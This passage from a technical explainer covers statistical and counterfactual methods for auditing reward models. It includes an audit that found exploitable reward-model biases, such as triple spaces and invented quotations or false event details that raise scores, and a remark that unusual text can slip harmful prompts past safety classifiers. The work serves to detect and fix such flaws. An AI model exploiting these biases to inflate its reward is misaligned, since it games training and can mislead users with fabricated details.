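2. Find the largest k at which the kth e-value is at least K / (kα).
3. Report the hypotheses with the k largest e-values.

Suppose an agent has tested 20 hypotheses and wants a false discovery rate of at most 0.10. The three largest e-values are 250, 110 and 70, and the rest are below 10.

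| Rank | E-value | Cutoff if K = 20 | Cutoff if K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 200 | 500 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 250 |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 | 166.7 |
| 4 | below 10 | 50 | 125 |
| 20 | below 10 | 10 | 25 |

With K = 20, the agent reports three findings.

The proof starts from the fact that if the procedure reports R hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least K/(Rα), so 1/R is at most α/K times that e-value. Each false finding adds 1/R to the share of findings that are false, so the expected false share is at most α/K times the sum of the expected e-values of all the true null hypotheses. There are at most K of these, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α.

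This argument does not require the e-values to be independent, so it still holds when two hypotheses concern nearly the same feature. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee for p-values, by contrast, can fail when tests are correlated. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-BH also remains valid when earlier results are used to decide which hypotheses get more data and when to stop the whole search.

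The drawback is that e-BH misses more real effects. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's false discovery rate is often far below the target, so it could have reported more. In the earlier example with a fixed list of 200 candidates, Benjamini–Hochberg kept five, and the smallest p-value was 0.0001. Converting that p-value gives an e-value of 50 with κ = 0.5 and no more than about 400 with any κ. The e-BH cutoff for the top candidate would be 2,000, and e-BH would report nothing. E-values are more useful when an agent can return to a promising hypothesis and multiply the e-values from several batches.

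### Why the number of hypotheses matters

The proof treats K as fixed in advance, but an agent doesn't know how many hypotheses it will test. It can set K to the largest number its budget allows, which is 50 for 1,500 queries in batches of 30. If it then used the whole budget on only 20 hypotheses, with several batches for some of them, it would still have to use the last column of the table and would report none of its three findings.

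Using the actual number of hypotheses, 20, can break the guarantee. Suppose every hypothesis is false, and the agent tests the kth one with a fair $1 bet that pays 10 × k dollars with probability 1/(10 × k) and nothing otherwise. The agent stops at its first win and sets K to the number tested so far. A win on the kth bet then always meets the cutoff of k/0.10, which equals the payout. The chance of a win within 20 hypotheses is 31%, and any finding would be false, so the false discovery rate is 31% instead of 10%. The guarantee fails because the agent's stopping rule makes K small exactly when an e-value happens to be large.

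### How DISCO searches

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) presents DISCO, a method that can safely use the actual number. DISCO looks for patterns in a model's behavior rather than striking single examples. A null hypothesis might be that a model exceeds 100 words in at most 20% of its summaries of a famous novel.

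Each round goes as follows:

1. A language model, the selector, picks an existing hypothesis or proposes a new one.
2. If the hypothesis is new, an agent chooses its statistical test, direction and baseline before seeing any responses. These stay the same in later rounds.
3. A separate call to a language model, with no access to earlier responses, writes a new batch of prompts for the hypothesis.
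4. The target model responds, and the agent labels or measures the responses and runs the test.
5. DISCO converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.
6. DISCO freezes the hypothesis if the total has reached an upper limit or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of rounds. A frozen hypothesis gets no more queries.

When the budget runs out, DISCO applies e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses it tested. In the experiments with language and image models, the upper limit was 50, and there were at most three rounds. The selector also abandoned any hypothesis whose total fell below 0.99.

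The selector sees only the text of past hypotheses, how many rounds each has had, and which of a few coarse bins its total fell into after each round. It doesn't see the target's responses or the exact totals. With three bins, the ranges are below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, and 50 or more. A null hypothesis can therefore affect how many others the selector proposes only through its bins. Once the bins are known, the exact total gives no further information about K, which repairs the step in the proof that fails when K depends on the results.

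### The two guarantees

The first guarantee applies before the search starts. In the version with two bins, above and below the upper limit, it is

FDR ≤ αA + MH

M is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. H is the probability that a null hypothesis reaches the upper limit within its permitted rounds, and A is the average total of a null hypothesis that stays below the limit. The auditor calculates A and H by simulating null hypotheses. The first term is the e-BH bound with A in place of 1. The second term covers runs in which some null hypothesis reaches the limit, assuming that every discovery in those runs is false.

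Madras and colleagues give values for α = 0.05 and M = 30. With κ = 0.5 and a limit of 200, A is about 1 and H is 0.00006, so the bound is 0.052. With κ = 0.2 and a limit of 50, A is 0.75 but H is 0.0026, and the bound rises to 0.12. A more careful calculation that accounts for the total budget lowers this to 0.068. The auditor can then run e-BH at a stricter α to bring the bound down to 0.05.

The second guarantee uses the results of a particular run. Suppose DISCO tested 20 hypotheses with the bolder settings, and eight reached the limit. If none of those eight is null, only the other 12 can produce false findings. The factor that replaces A is then at most 12 × 0.75 / 20 = 0.45, so DISCO can run e-BH at 0.10/0.45 = 0.22 and still keep the expected false share below 0.10. If runs typically test 20 hypotheses, the chance that at least one null hypothesis in a run reaches the limit is at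 most about 20 × 0.0026, or 5%.

The experiments with language and image models used this second guarantee, with a target of 0.10. The bound on the chance of a null hypothesis reaching the limit averaged 4.1% for text tasks and 2.3% for image tasks. Adding these averages to the target gives bounds on the ordinary false discovery rate of about 0.14 for text and 0.12 for images, slightly weaker than the headline 0.10.

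Both guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- The auditor sets the freezing limits before the search.
- The auditor also sets the bins in advance, and the selector learns nothing else about the responses.
- The p-values of null hypotheses follow a known distribution. Tests on counts need some added randomness to achieve this.
- The target's response depends only on the current prompt, which is true of an unchanging model without memory.

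If the auditor doesn't know the distribution of the p-values, only that they are valid, the first bound becomes α + M/(upper limit). With 30 hypotheses and a limit of 50, the added term is 0.6, which makes the guarantee useless. Reducing that term to 0.01 would require a limit of 3,000.

### Checking findings without an answer key

Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on five tasks, with budgets of 400 to 900 queries:

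- which recipes Gemini makes longer in French than in English
- on which contested topics GPT-4o mini answers without hedging words
- when an image model draws orange cats
- when it draws right-handed people
- when it can complete a symmetrical pattern

Nobody has a complete list of what these models do, so the researchers estimated the false discovery rate by replication. They gave a new agent only the text of a finding and told it to try to disprove the finding as well as prove it. The agent wrote 100 new prompts, collected the responses and ran one test.

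P-values for null hypotheses should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should exceed 0.5, while p-values for real behaviors should almost never exceed it. The main estimate of the false discovery rate was therefore twice the share of findings with p-values above 0.5. If three of ten findings have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 60%.

This method overestimates the number of false findings when some are the opposite of the truth. For example, one model predicted that it would complete fewer than 90% of certain complex patterns correctly, but it got 99 out of 100 right, giving a p-value of 1.00. Mistakes like this nearly always have p-values above 0.5, so the method effectively counts each one twice. The researchers also calculated a simpler estimate that counts a finding as false if its replication p-value exceeds 0.05. The two estimates mostly agreed on average.

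The replication is not fully independent, because the same language model proposed the findings and wrote the new prompts. If the model tends to describe cat pictures or recipes in a particular way, that tendency affects both stages.

### What the tests found

The researchers compared DISCO with five methods in which language models report findings without any statistical test. The simplest prompts the target to describe its own behavior. The most adaptive, the investigator agent, keeps a log of all prompts and responses and uses it to plan the next batch. The false discovery rates of these methods, averaged over the tasks, ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Rates on single tasks varied more. One method had a rate of 0.08 on recipes when Claude ran the search, and another had a rate of 1.00 on handedness.

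The researchers then had each method spend half its budget proposing findings and the other half testing them on new prompts, and applied e-BH to the results. This brought most false discovery rates near or below the target of 0.10, but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. A few rates stayed too high, such as 0.29 for self-descriptions on the handedness task. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too poorly specified to verify.

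The table shows the average number of true discoveries per run and the estimated false discovery rate. A discovery counts as true if it replicated with a p-value of at most 0.05.

| Method | Text: true discoveries | Text: false discovery rate | Images: true discoveries | Images: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no test | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
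| Round-by-round search, K reserved in advance | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| Round-by-round search, any e-value of at least 10 | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

The fairest comparison for DISCO is the search that reserved K in advance, since it also worked round by round. DISCO found about 60% more true behaviors than that search in both text and images. The untested methods could return only a capped number of findings, which limited their counts. On the symmetry task, DISCO had no real advantage, with about one true discovery per run.

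Reporting every hypothesis with an e-value of at least 10 did about as well as DISCO, although this rule does not guarantee control of the false discovery rate. That may be because many of the agents' hypotheses on these tasks were right. In a simulation where real behaviors were rare, the rule's false discovery rate exceeded the target, while DISCO's did not.

Hiding the responses from the selector did surprisingly little harm. The researchers also ran a version in which the selector saw exact e-values and summaries of the responses. This version is valid under the second guarantee, but its bound is weaker if a total ends just below the limit. It made 5.3 true discoveries on text tasks and 6.8 on image tasks, compared with 8.9 and 7.0 for the version with three bins.

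### Using the method on a reward model

All these tests used models that generate text or images, so applying DISCO to reward models or safety classifiers would go beyond what they covered. For a reward model, the hypothesis could be that triple spaces raise the reward, and each round could compare the rewards for 30 new answers with and without them. E-value methods for auditing AI are new. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), which develops tests for audits with any sampling and stopping scheme, found no earlier e-value framework for highly targeted audits.

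A reward model normally gives a text the same score every time, whereas a generative model can give different responses to the same prompt. For a reward model, the randomness behind the p-value therefore has to come entirely from the choice of texts. Drawing the texts at random from a large pool would be safer than having a language model write them. The selector also should not see the texts, because they determine the scores.

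The coarse bins might also be a bigger drawback here, because a selector given only bins would have missed the typo that led Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's evolutionary search to the triple spaces. Sample splitting would let an agent explore freely before the tests start.

### Findings that depend on how the prompts were written

Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may not hold for prompts written differently from their system's. In one finding they replicated, an image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one. If the language model that writes the prompts tends to put gentle cats on sunny windowsills, the sunlight could be responsible. New prompts from the same language model would probably include the same windowsills, so the finding would still replicate.

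Something similar could easily happen with lists. A language model asked to write prompts for testing whether lists raise the reward may write mostly how-to questions, where Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found a much larger effect than on a broad mix. The finding would pass e-BH and a test on 100 new queries, but would be wrong as a claim about prompts in general. It would not count toward the false discovery rate, because the effect is real for the prompts tested.

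DISCO's instructions reduce the problem by calling for detailed hypotheses that specify how to measure the behavior. An auditor can go further by repeating the test with prompts from a second source, such as real users. Suppose the e-value is 150 with the language model's prompts and 0.8 with the users'. The average of two e-values is a valid e-value, and here it is 75.4, which is strong evidence that the effect exists for at least one source. To claim that the effect exists for both, the auditor has to use the smaller value, 0.8, which is no evidence for that claim.

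## Confirming a shortcut by editing the text

A reward model calculates its score from only the prompt and the response. If an auditor rewrites an answer's list as prose and scores both versions, the type of question and the model that wrote the answer stay the same, so neither can confound the comparison. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning they are supposed to differ only in the candidate feature.

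A language model usually makes the edit, and it tends to change other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected nearly all typos in the texts it rewrote, whatever it had been asked to change. If the reward model penalises typos, the edited version gains points unrelated to the feature. Editing therefore removes the confounding in the dataset but adds the rewriter's unintended changes.

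### Three estimates of one effect

As before, W is 1 if a text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and R is the score. This section omits the prompt from the notation and writes the score of a text y as R(y). Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that has the feature if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0.

The *naive* estimate compares different texts:

mean of R(y) where W = 1, minus mean of R(y) where W = 0

The *single-rewrite* estimate compares each text with its own rewrite, then averages the differences:

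- if W = 1: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y)

The *double-rewrite* estimate, which Reber and colleagues call RATE, ignores the original's score. It reverses the edit with another rewrite and compares the two rewrites:

- if W = 1: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average effect over the texts that originally had the feature is the effect on the treated, and the average over the texts that lacked it is the effect on the untreated. The average over all texts is the average treatment effect.

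Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews. Their feature is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
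| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

GPT-4o removed the opening "It was" from the vowel review, as instructed, but also corrected the typos. When it reversed the edit, it restored "It was" but not the typos. The single-rewrite effect of −2.0 is therefore the penalty for typos. With the double rewrite, both texts are without typos, and there is no effect. Averaged over these two reviews, the naive estimate is −2.4, the single-rewrite estimate is −1.0 and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.05.

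The extra rewrite is cheap. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost the researchers about $60.

### When the rewriter's errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average under two assumptions:

- **Direction does not matter.** The rewriter's side changes follow the same distribution whether it is adding the feature or removing it.
- **Side changes add to the reward without interaction.** The score is a sum, R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ), where Z stands for properties that the rewriter never changes, such as topic, and ξ for those it might change, such as spelling.

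For a text that had the feature, write ξ′ for the side properties after one rewrite and ξ″ for those after two. The double-rewrite difference is

A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + B(ξ″) − B(ξ′)

Because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average and leave the true effect. The single-rewrite difference instead has a leftover term, B(ξ) − B(ξ′), where ξ describes the original text. In the typo example, this term is −2.0.

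A simple example violates the assumption about direction. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points for bold text and nothing for lists. The rewriter bolds the first words of each item whenever it makes a list, and removes the bold whenever it turns a list into prose. Every list version then scores 0.3 points higher than its prose version, however many times the text is rewritten, and the auditor attributes the effect of the bold to the list.

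In an example from Reber and colleagues' data, GPT-4o made an answer negative by changing what a criminal justice degree is "able" to do to what it is "unable" to do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. The double-rewrite effect, which is the difference of 0.07 between the two rewrites, probably reflects accuracy as well as tone, because the negative version was likely also false.

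*RewardExplainer* provides further evidence that it matters whether an edit adds or removes a feature. When a language model rewrote answers directly, a GPT-5-mini judge rated the quality of the rewrites at an average of 9.38 out of 10 for adding a behaviour and 7.97 for removing one. With the paper's own method, which gives the rewriter evidence to guide its edits, the averages were 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing. The ratings suggest that removing a feature cleanly is harder than adding it, but they do not measure how much the rewriting errors changed the reward.

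The other assumption fails if, for example, a reward model gives 0.5 points for a list, but only in answers without typos. If 40% of the original answers have typos, the average effect of a list is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The rewriter corrects the typos in every answer, so the double rewrite gives an estimate of 0.5, which is the effect in answers without typos, instead of the dataset average of 0.3.

The proof also requires the side changes to stop after one rewrite. Suppose a text has 20 typos, each typo lowers the score by 0.1 points, and each rewrite corrects half of the remaining typos, leaving 10 after the first rewrite and 5 after the second. The double-rewrite effect is then 0.5 points too high for texts that had the feature and 0.5 points too low for texts that lacked it. These errors cancel in the average treatment effect if the two groups are equally large, but the estimated effects on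 the treated and the untreated are both wrong. An auditor can check for this by rewriting a sample a third and fourth time to see whether the scores keep drifting.

### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with different proportions of misspelled words. As the proportion rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

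In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and estimated the effect of a review's length, which should be close to zero. They resampled the reviews so that the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate closely followed this correlation between length and sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate barely moved.

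They also estimated how helpfulness affects the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM, using 5,148 answers sampled to make helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity. The true effect is unknown, but it should not depend on how they sampled the answers. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while both rewrite estimates stayed roughly constant.

The typo experiment is an easy test for the double rewrite because GPT-4o corrects typos in either direction, so the assumption about direction holds almost automatically. None of the three experiments planted a side change that occurs in only one direction, so they provide little evidence about how well the method handles the bold-text problem.

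### How much length bias remains

When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the naive estimates of length's effect were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. They conclude that "length bias" in these models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. The naive method also overstated the effects of complexity and helpfulness and understated the effect of sentiment.

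One of their sample texts, an informal answer about solid-state drives, shows how this can happen. The original scored 0.134 on ArmoRM, a longer rewrite scored 0.174, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.163. The single-rewrite effect of length is 0.040 and the double-rewrite effect is 0.010. About three quarters of the apparent benefit remained after GPT-4o shortened the text, probably mostly because GPT-4o had also tidied the answer's spelling and layout.

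NCSOFT designed a reward model to reduce several suspected biases in an earlier one, including length bias. According to the double-rewrite estimate, length bias fell less than it first appeared to, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

All the reward models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for current ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double-rewrite procedure on later reward models and AI judges, which preferred the more verbose version in 60.1% of cases. But rewriting for length can also change the content. In their example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise became longer by mentioning jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. A reward model might reasonably score the longer version higher for this added detail. Shortening the answer again would probably remove the detail, so the double rewrite would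 not cancel its effect.

Editing correct answers to maths problems gives firmer control over content. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, then compared both versions with wrong answers of about 184 words. In this test, several newer reward models penalised length, whereas an older one chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose. The researchers rewrote each answer only once, so the newer models' penalty may partly reflect other changes made during the expansion.

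### Checking the edits

An auditor can avoid rewriter errors when a simple program can make the edit. For example, when Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Simple programs can make such edits only for features with a precise form, and the edited text may still read oddly.

For other features, the auditor has to check what the rewriter did. A program can confirm that a feature such as "never" is gone, as Ravuru and Srivastava's does, but it won't detect a change in the sentence's meaning. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of AI judges, accepts a rewritten text only if it meets preservation constraints, including limits on length and word overlap. These limits catch broad rewrites but would allow "often" to be replaced with "always".

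Strict instructions help keep edits small. The rewriting prompt in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires exactly one change, which must make a scientific sentence claim more than its evidence supports. The facts and register must stay the same, and the length must stay within a set percentage. But if the edit shortens the sentence, the model has to make up the length elsewhere, so controlling length requires another change.

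A model judge can look for changes in meaning, but it is less reliable when much of the text has changed. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four judges on the same small change of meaning, shown either alone or within a broader rewrite. The rewrite raised the rate of wrongful approval by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. DeepSeek, for example, rejected the change from "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake familiarity for understanding" when nothing else differed, but approved it inside a rewrite, even though its explanation mentioned the switch. With a checklist, three judges approved at most one altered passage each, but Gemma still approved 19 of 80. An auditor should therefore show the judge each changed phrase separately as well as the complete texts.

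People can catch errors that model judges miss, but they can read only a sample. In an audit of 100 edits that Ravuru and Srivastava's checks had accepted, 94 kept the correct label. The other six could make a model appear to rely on a feature when it doesn't. In the contradiction task, the researchers said that a model relied on a feature only if the predicted probability fell by at least 3 percentage points on average. If 6% of the edits removed the contradiction itself, and the model's probability fell by 60 points in each of those cases, the average would fall by 3.6 points even if the model used no shortcut.

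Wang and colleagues used models from three companies to rewrite text. Using several rewriters reduces dependence on any one model's habits, but not on habits the models share, such as correcting typos.

### Placebo edits

Almost any edit can change a reward model's score. In one example from *reWordBench* (2025), changing only a few words drastically changed a leading reward model's scores and reversed its ranking of two answers. A change in score after an edit is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the auditor knows how much a similar edit, unrelated to the suspected feature, would change the score.

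A placebo edit provides this comparison. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses one to study systems that retrieve documents, rewrite them and pass them to a language model that answers a question. To find out whether the rewritten text helps because it contains the answer, the researchers replaced the answer with a mask marker and measured how far the model's performance fell. They then masked a different passage of the same size and subtracted that change:

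effect = change after removing the answer − change after the placebo edit

Any disturbance caused by the marker itself cancels.

Suppose deleting a flattering sentence lowers a reward model's score by 0.5 points on average, and deleting a neutral sentence of the same length from the same answers lowers it by 0.3. The flattery then accounts for only 0.2 points, and the rest comes from the answer being shorter or less complete. Calculating the difference for each answer before averaging keeps answers that are sensitive to any edit from distorting the comparison.

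Placebo edits are useful even if their average effect is zero, because the spread of their effects shows how much an irrelevant edit can change the score in a single pair. If placebo edits often move the score by a point, three striking examples of a suspected shortcut are weak evidence that it exists.

The placebo has to resemble the real edit. To test the effect of a list, the auditor could ask the same rewriter to rephrase the passage but keep it as prose. This placebo would still not control for bold text, because the rewriter adds bold only when it makes a list. The table compares what each safeguard can do.

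| Safeguard | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks for the feature | The rewriter failed to add or remove it | Any other change to the text |
| Limits on length and word overlap | A broad rewrite | One changed word that alters the meaning |
| Model judge | A change in meaning or tone | A small change of meaning inside a broad rewrite |
| Human audit | A change in meaning, or unnatural wording | Errors outside the sample that people read |
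| Several rewriters | A habit of one rewriter | A habit that all the rewriters share |
| Double rewrite | Side changes that occur in both directions | Side changes that occur in only one direction |
| Placebo edit | A reaction to editing in general | Side changes that occur only with the feature |

No safeguard in the table reliably catches a side change that always accompanies the feature. The auditor has to notice it by reading pairs, then test it as a separate candidate, for example by adding bold to prose and removing it from lists.

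### Intervening on internal features

An auditor with access to the reward model's weights can leave the text alone and change the activations inside the model. Fein and colleagues did this for length. They averaged the final activations for verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to get a direction p of length 1. They then removed this direction from each activation vector h:

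h_new = h − (p·h)p

If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, r = w·h, the edit changes it by −(p·h)(p·w). The score stays the same if the model gives the direction p no weight, so a change in score is direct evidence that the model uses that direction.

In the older reward model, removing the direction reduced the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had built the direction from maths answers, but it also worked on other kinds of text. Sycophancy was harder to isolate. They could not make the models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right, or causing other problems.

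This kind of test avoids the rewriter but has a similar weakness. The direction is found from pairs of verbose and concise answers, which differ in more than length, so it may include some of those other differences. The experiment shows that the score depends on the direction, but whether "length" is an accurate name for that direction depends on the pairs used to find it.

Sparse-autoencoder features raise the further question of which ones to intervene on. Guo and colleagues compared the scores that researchers use to discover such features with the effects of changing them in four language models. If F is the model's output and Δ is the change made to its activations H, the approximate effect is

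α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Computing the gradient ∇F takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

The study proves that discovery scores do not, in general, determine α. Suppose two activations are always equal on ordinary prompts, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first activation gives a slope of 1, but changing the first activation alone does not change the output. Ordinary prompts can't reveal this, because the two activations never differ on them.

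For features chosen by a statistical importance method, the typical effect per unit of change was only 2.8% to 4.6% of what a regression on the feature predicted. In an example picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

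The gradient predicted the effects of small interventions almost exactly. When the researchers changed a feature by as much as its largest observed activation, the prediction usually still had the right sign. When they changed it by five times that much, the prediction was wrong by more than half in most cases. An auditor can therefore use gradients to choose which features to test, but should confirm the choice by making a change of realistic size and rescoring.

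Guo and colleagues studied one layer in each of four models, none of them a reward model, on 11 tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. The proof covers a broad class of models, but the size of the gap in reward models is unknown. Even after confirming an internal feature, a developer still has to test edited text to learn what kind of text will exploit it.

### Effect size and significance

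With enough pairs, an auditor can detect effects that hardly matter. Suppose a feature raises the reward by 0.05 points and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.022, so the p-value is about 0.025. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.05 raises the probability that the text with the feature is preferred from 50% to only 51.2%.

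Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. In 4,800 scored responses, the correlations were statistically significant but averaged only about 0.1 in size, or about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. Some individual styles mattered more, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation.

Raw scores are not comparable between reward models. The film reviews above scored between −5 and −8 on one model, while many answers scored about 0.1 on ArmoRM. A change of 0.05 would be trivial on the first model but large on ArmoRM. Reber and colleagues therefore report Cohen's d, which divides an effect by a standard deviation.

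The standardized size of an effect depends on which standard deviation it is divided by. If a feature adds between 0 and 0.1 points to nearly every answer, the average effect of 0.05 may be twice the standard deviation of the paired differences. If the standard deviation of scores between answers is 1, the same effect is only 0.05 standard deviations. The larger ratio shows that the model responds consistently to the feature. The smaller one is more useful for deciding whether to repair the model, because it shows that the feature would rarely change which answer wins.

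### Text that no model would write

Editing can also produce text that the reward model would never score in practice. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. GPT-4o produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The original question had no clear sentiment, so the rewrite's score is weak evidence of how the reward model treats negative answers.

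Triple spaces raise a different problem, because the edit is exact but the resulting text is very unusual. Wang and colleagues found triple spaces in 0.0% of the responses they sampled from ordinary language models. They warn that a language model trained on the reward may never learn some of the biases they found, because they involve text too unlike what it normally writes.

The RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model helps to judge whether training would favor an edited answer. The best trade-off between reward and drift multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β = 0.05, and an edited answer starts out e⁴⁰ times less likely than the unedited one but scores 1 point higher. The higher reward raises its relative probability by a factor of e²⁰, which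 still leaves it e²⁰ times less likely than the unedited answer. If it scored 3 points higher, the factor would be e⁶⁰ and the edited answer would become the more likely one. Training might still never reach that result, because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces.

An auditor can estimate the drop in probability by running both versions of the text through the language model that the reward will train. This is more informative than counting how often a feature occurs. The closing phrase "Hope this helps!" also appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses to Python questions, but a language model could start using it far more easily than triple spaces.

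Improbable text can be the main concern for a safety classifier, because people who want to get a harmful prompt past it can type anything, including triple spaces.

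## Auditing a reward model from start to finish

Several earlier examples, including the triple spaces and the preference for lists in how-to guides, came from Wang and colleagues' audit of Skywork-V2-8B. The audit shows how the separate steps fit together because it starts with no list of suspected features and ends with a test on unseen prompts. Skywork-V2-8B is an open reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and it led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The audit needs only the model's scores, not its weights.

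### The stages of the search

1. The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, conspiracy theories and ideas for TikTok videos. One language model imagined situations in which each topic might come up, and another wrote prompts for each situation.
2. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.
3. A language model read several scored answers to the same prompt and proposed features that might explain the scores. The researchers had reversed the scores, so the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst. They then asked for features common among the low scorers, which steered the proposals towards things that look like faults. They did not mention reward-model biases, in case the model simply listed famous ones.
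4. A language model grouped similar proposals, and 64 candidates per topic went forward.
5. In each of five rounds, GPT-5-mini added each candidate feature to answers from a batch of 16 or 32 prompts. The program kept the most promising candidates, and a language model wrote four variations on each for the next round.
6. The ten survivors for each topic faced a validation test on new prompts, with rewriters from three companies.
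7. The researchers removed duplicates and features that people would not object to, then tested the rest on a third set of prompts.

Step 5 selects candidate features that raise the reward but appear in answers that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rarely prefers. The program first drops up to 40% of the candidates, those with the smallest effects on the reward, and then up to 30%, those with the highest win rates with the judge. From the rest it takes the *Pareto frontier*, the candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. For example, a feature that raises the reward by 0.9 and wins 40% of the judge's comparisons would stay, and so would one that raises it by 0.4 and wins 10%. A feature that raises it by 0.3 and wins 20% would be off the frontier, because the second feature beats it on both measures. If there is room for more candidates, the program takes the next frontier from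 those that remain.

In validation, the effect on reward and the judge's preference against the feature both had to be significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates.

The final test was stricter. For each feature, the researchers calculated a p-value for each of the three rewriters, took the median, doubled it, and multiplied it by 17, the number of features tested. The result had to be below 0.01, so at least two rewriters had to produce p-values below about 0.0003. This protects against a mistake by any one rewriter.

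### What the audit found

Seven of the 20 topics yielded a total of 17 candidates for the final test, and 10 of those candidates were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The 17 included claiming to have searched for information, claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and describing the mistakes that get people caught when they do something unethical.

The triple spaces came from the political opinions topic. The table gives the figures for each step of the path described earlier, measured on the small training batches.

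| Feature | Mean change in reward | Share of comparisons the judge gave to the edited answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

A search that selected on reward alone would probably have dropped this line at the start, since spelling errors lowered the score. The errors most likely survived because the judge almost never preferred them, which put them at or near the frontier. The last step lowered the reward somewhat but produced a feature that the judge preferred much less often. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the reward model favoured them on most of the conversational topics, but not on every topic.

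In a second case, which concerns made-up events, the search raised the reward by adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper printed a correction. The original answer is that the assistant can't provide such information, and the edited one adds a denial from an invented editor-in-chief.

Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference behind this. Before seeing the test results, they wrote their own description, which called for specific false details about the event that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 ± 0.51 points, but the judge preferred the edited answer only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap implies a 93% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

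The quotation finding was real, but its description was too narrow. A developer who trained the reward model to ignore unsourced quotations might leave most of the problem in place. The broader description may also be wrong. The reward model may give higher scores to specific detail without detecting that the event never happened, in which case the same preference would do little harm on questions about real events.

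### How far to trust the edits

Wang and colleagues' method calls for rewriting each answer twice, once with the feature and once without it. To save money, they generally used the original answer as the version without it. Some originals already had the feature, which makes its effect look smaller. For instance, 33% of the answers about conspiracy theories already praised vigilance as responsible scepticism. Because only one of the two texts was rewritten, the estimate also includes the effects of other changes the rewriter made.

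The researchers told the rewriters to leave existing mistakes alone, and GPT-5-mini rated the great majority of the edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary. Unnecessary changes are of little concern for triple spaces, since the printed examples differ only in spacing.

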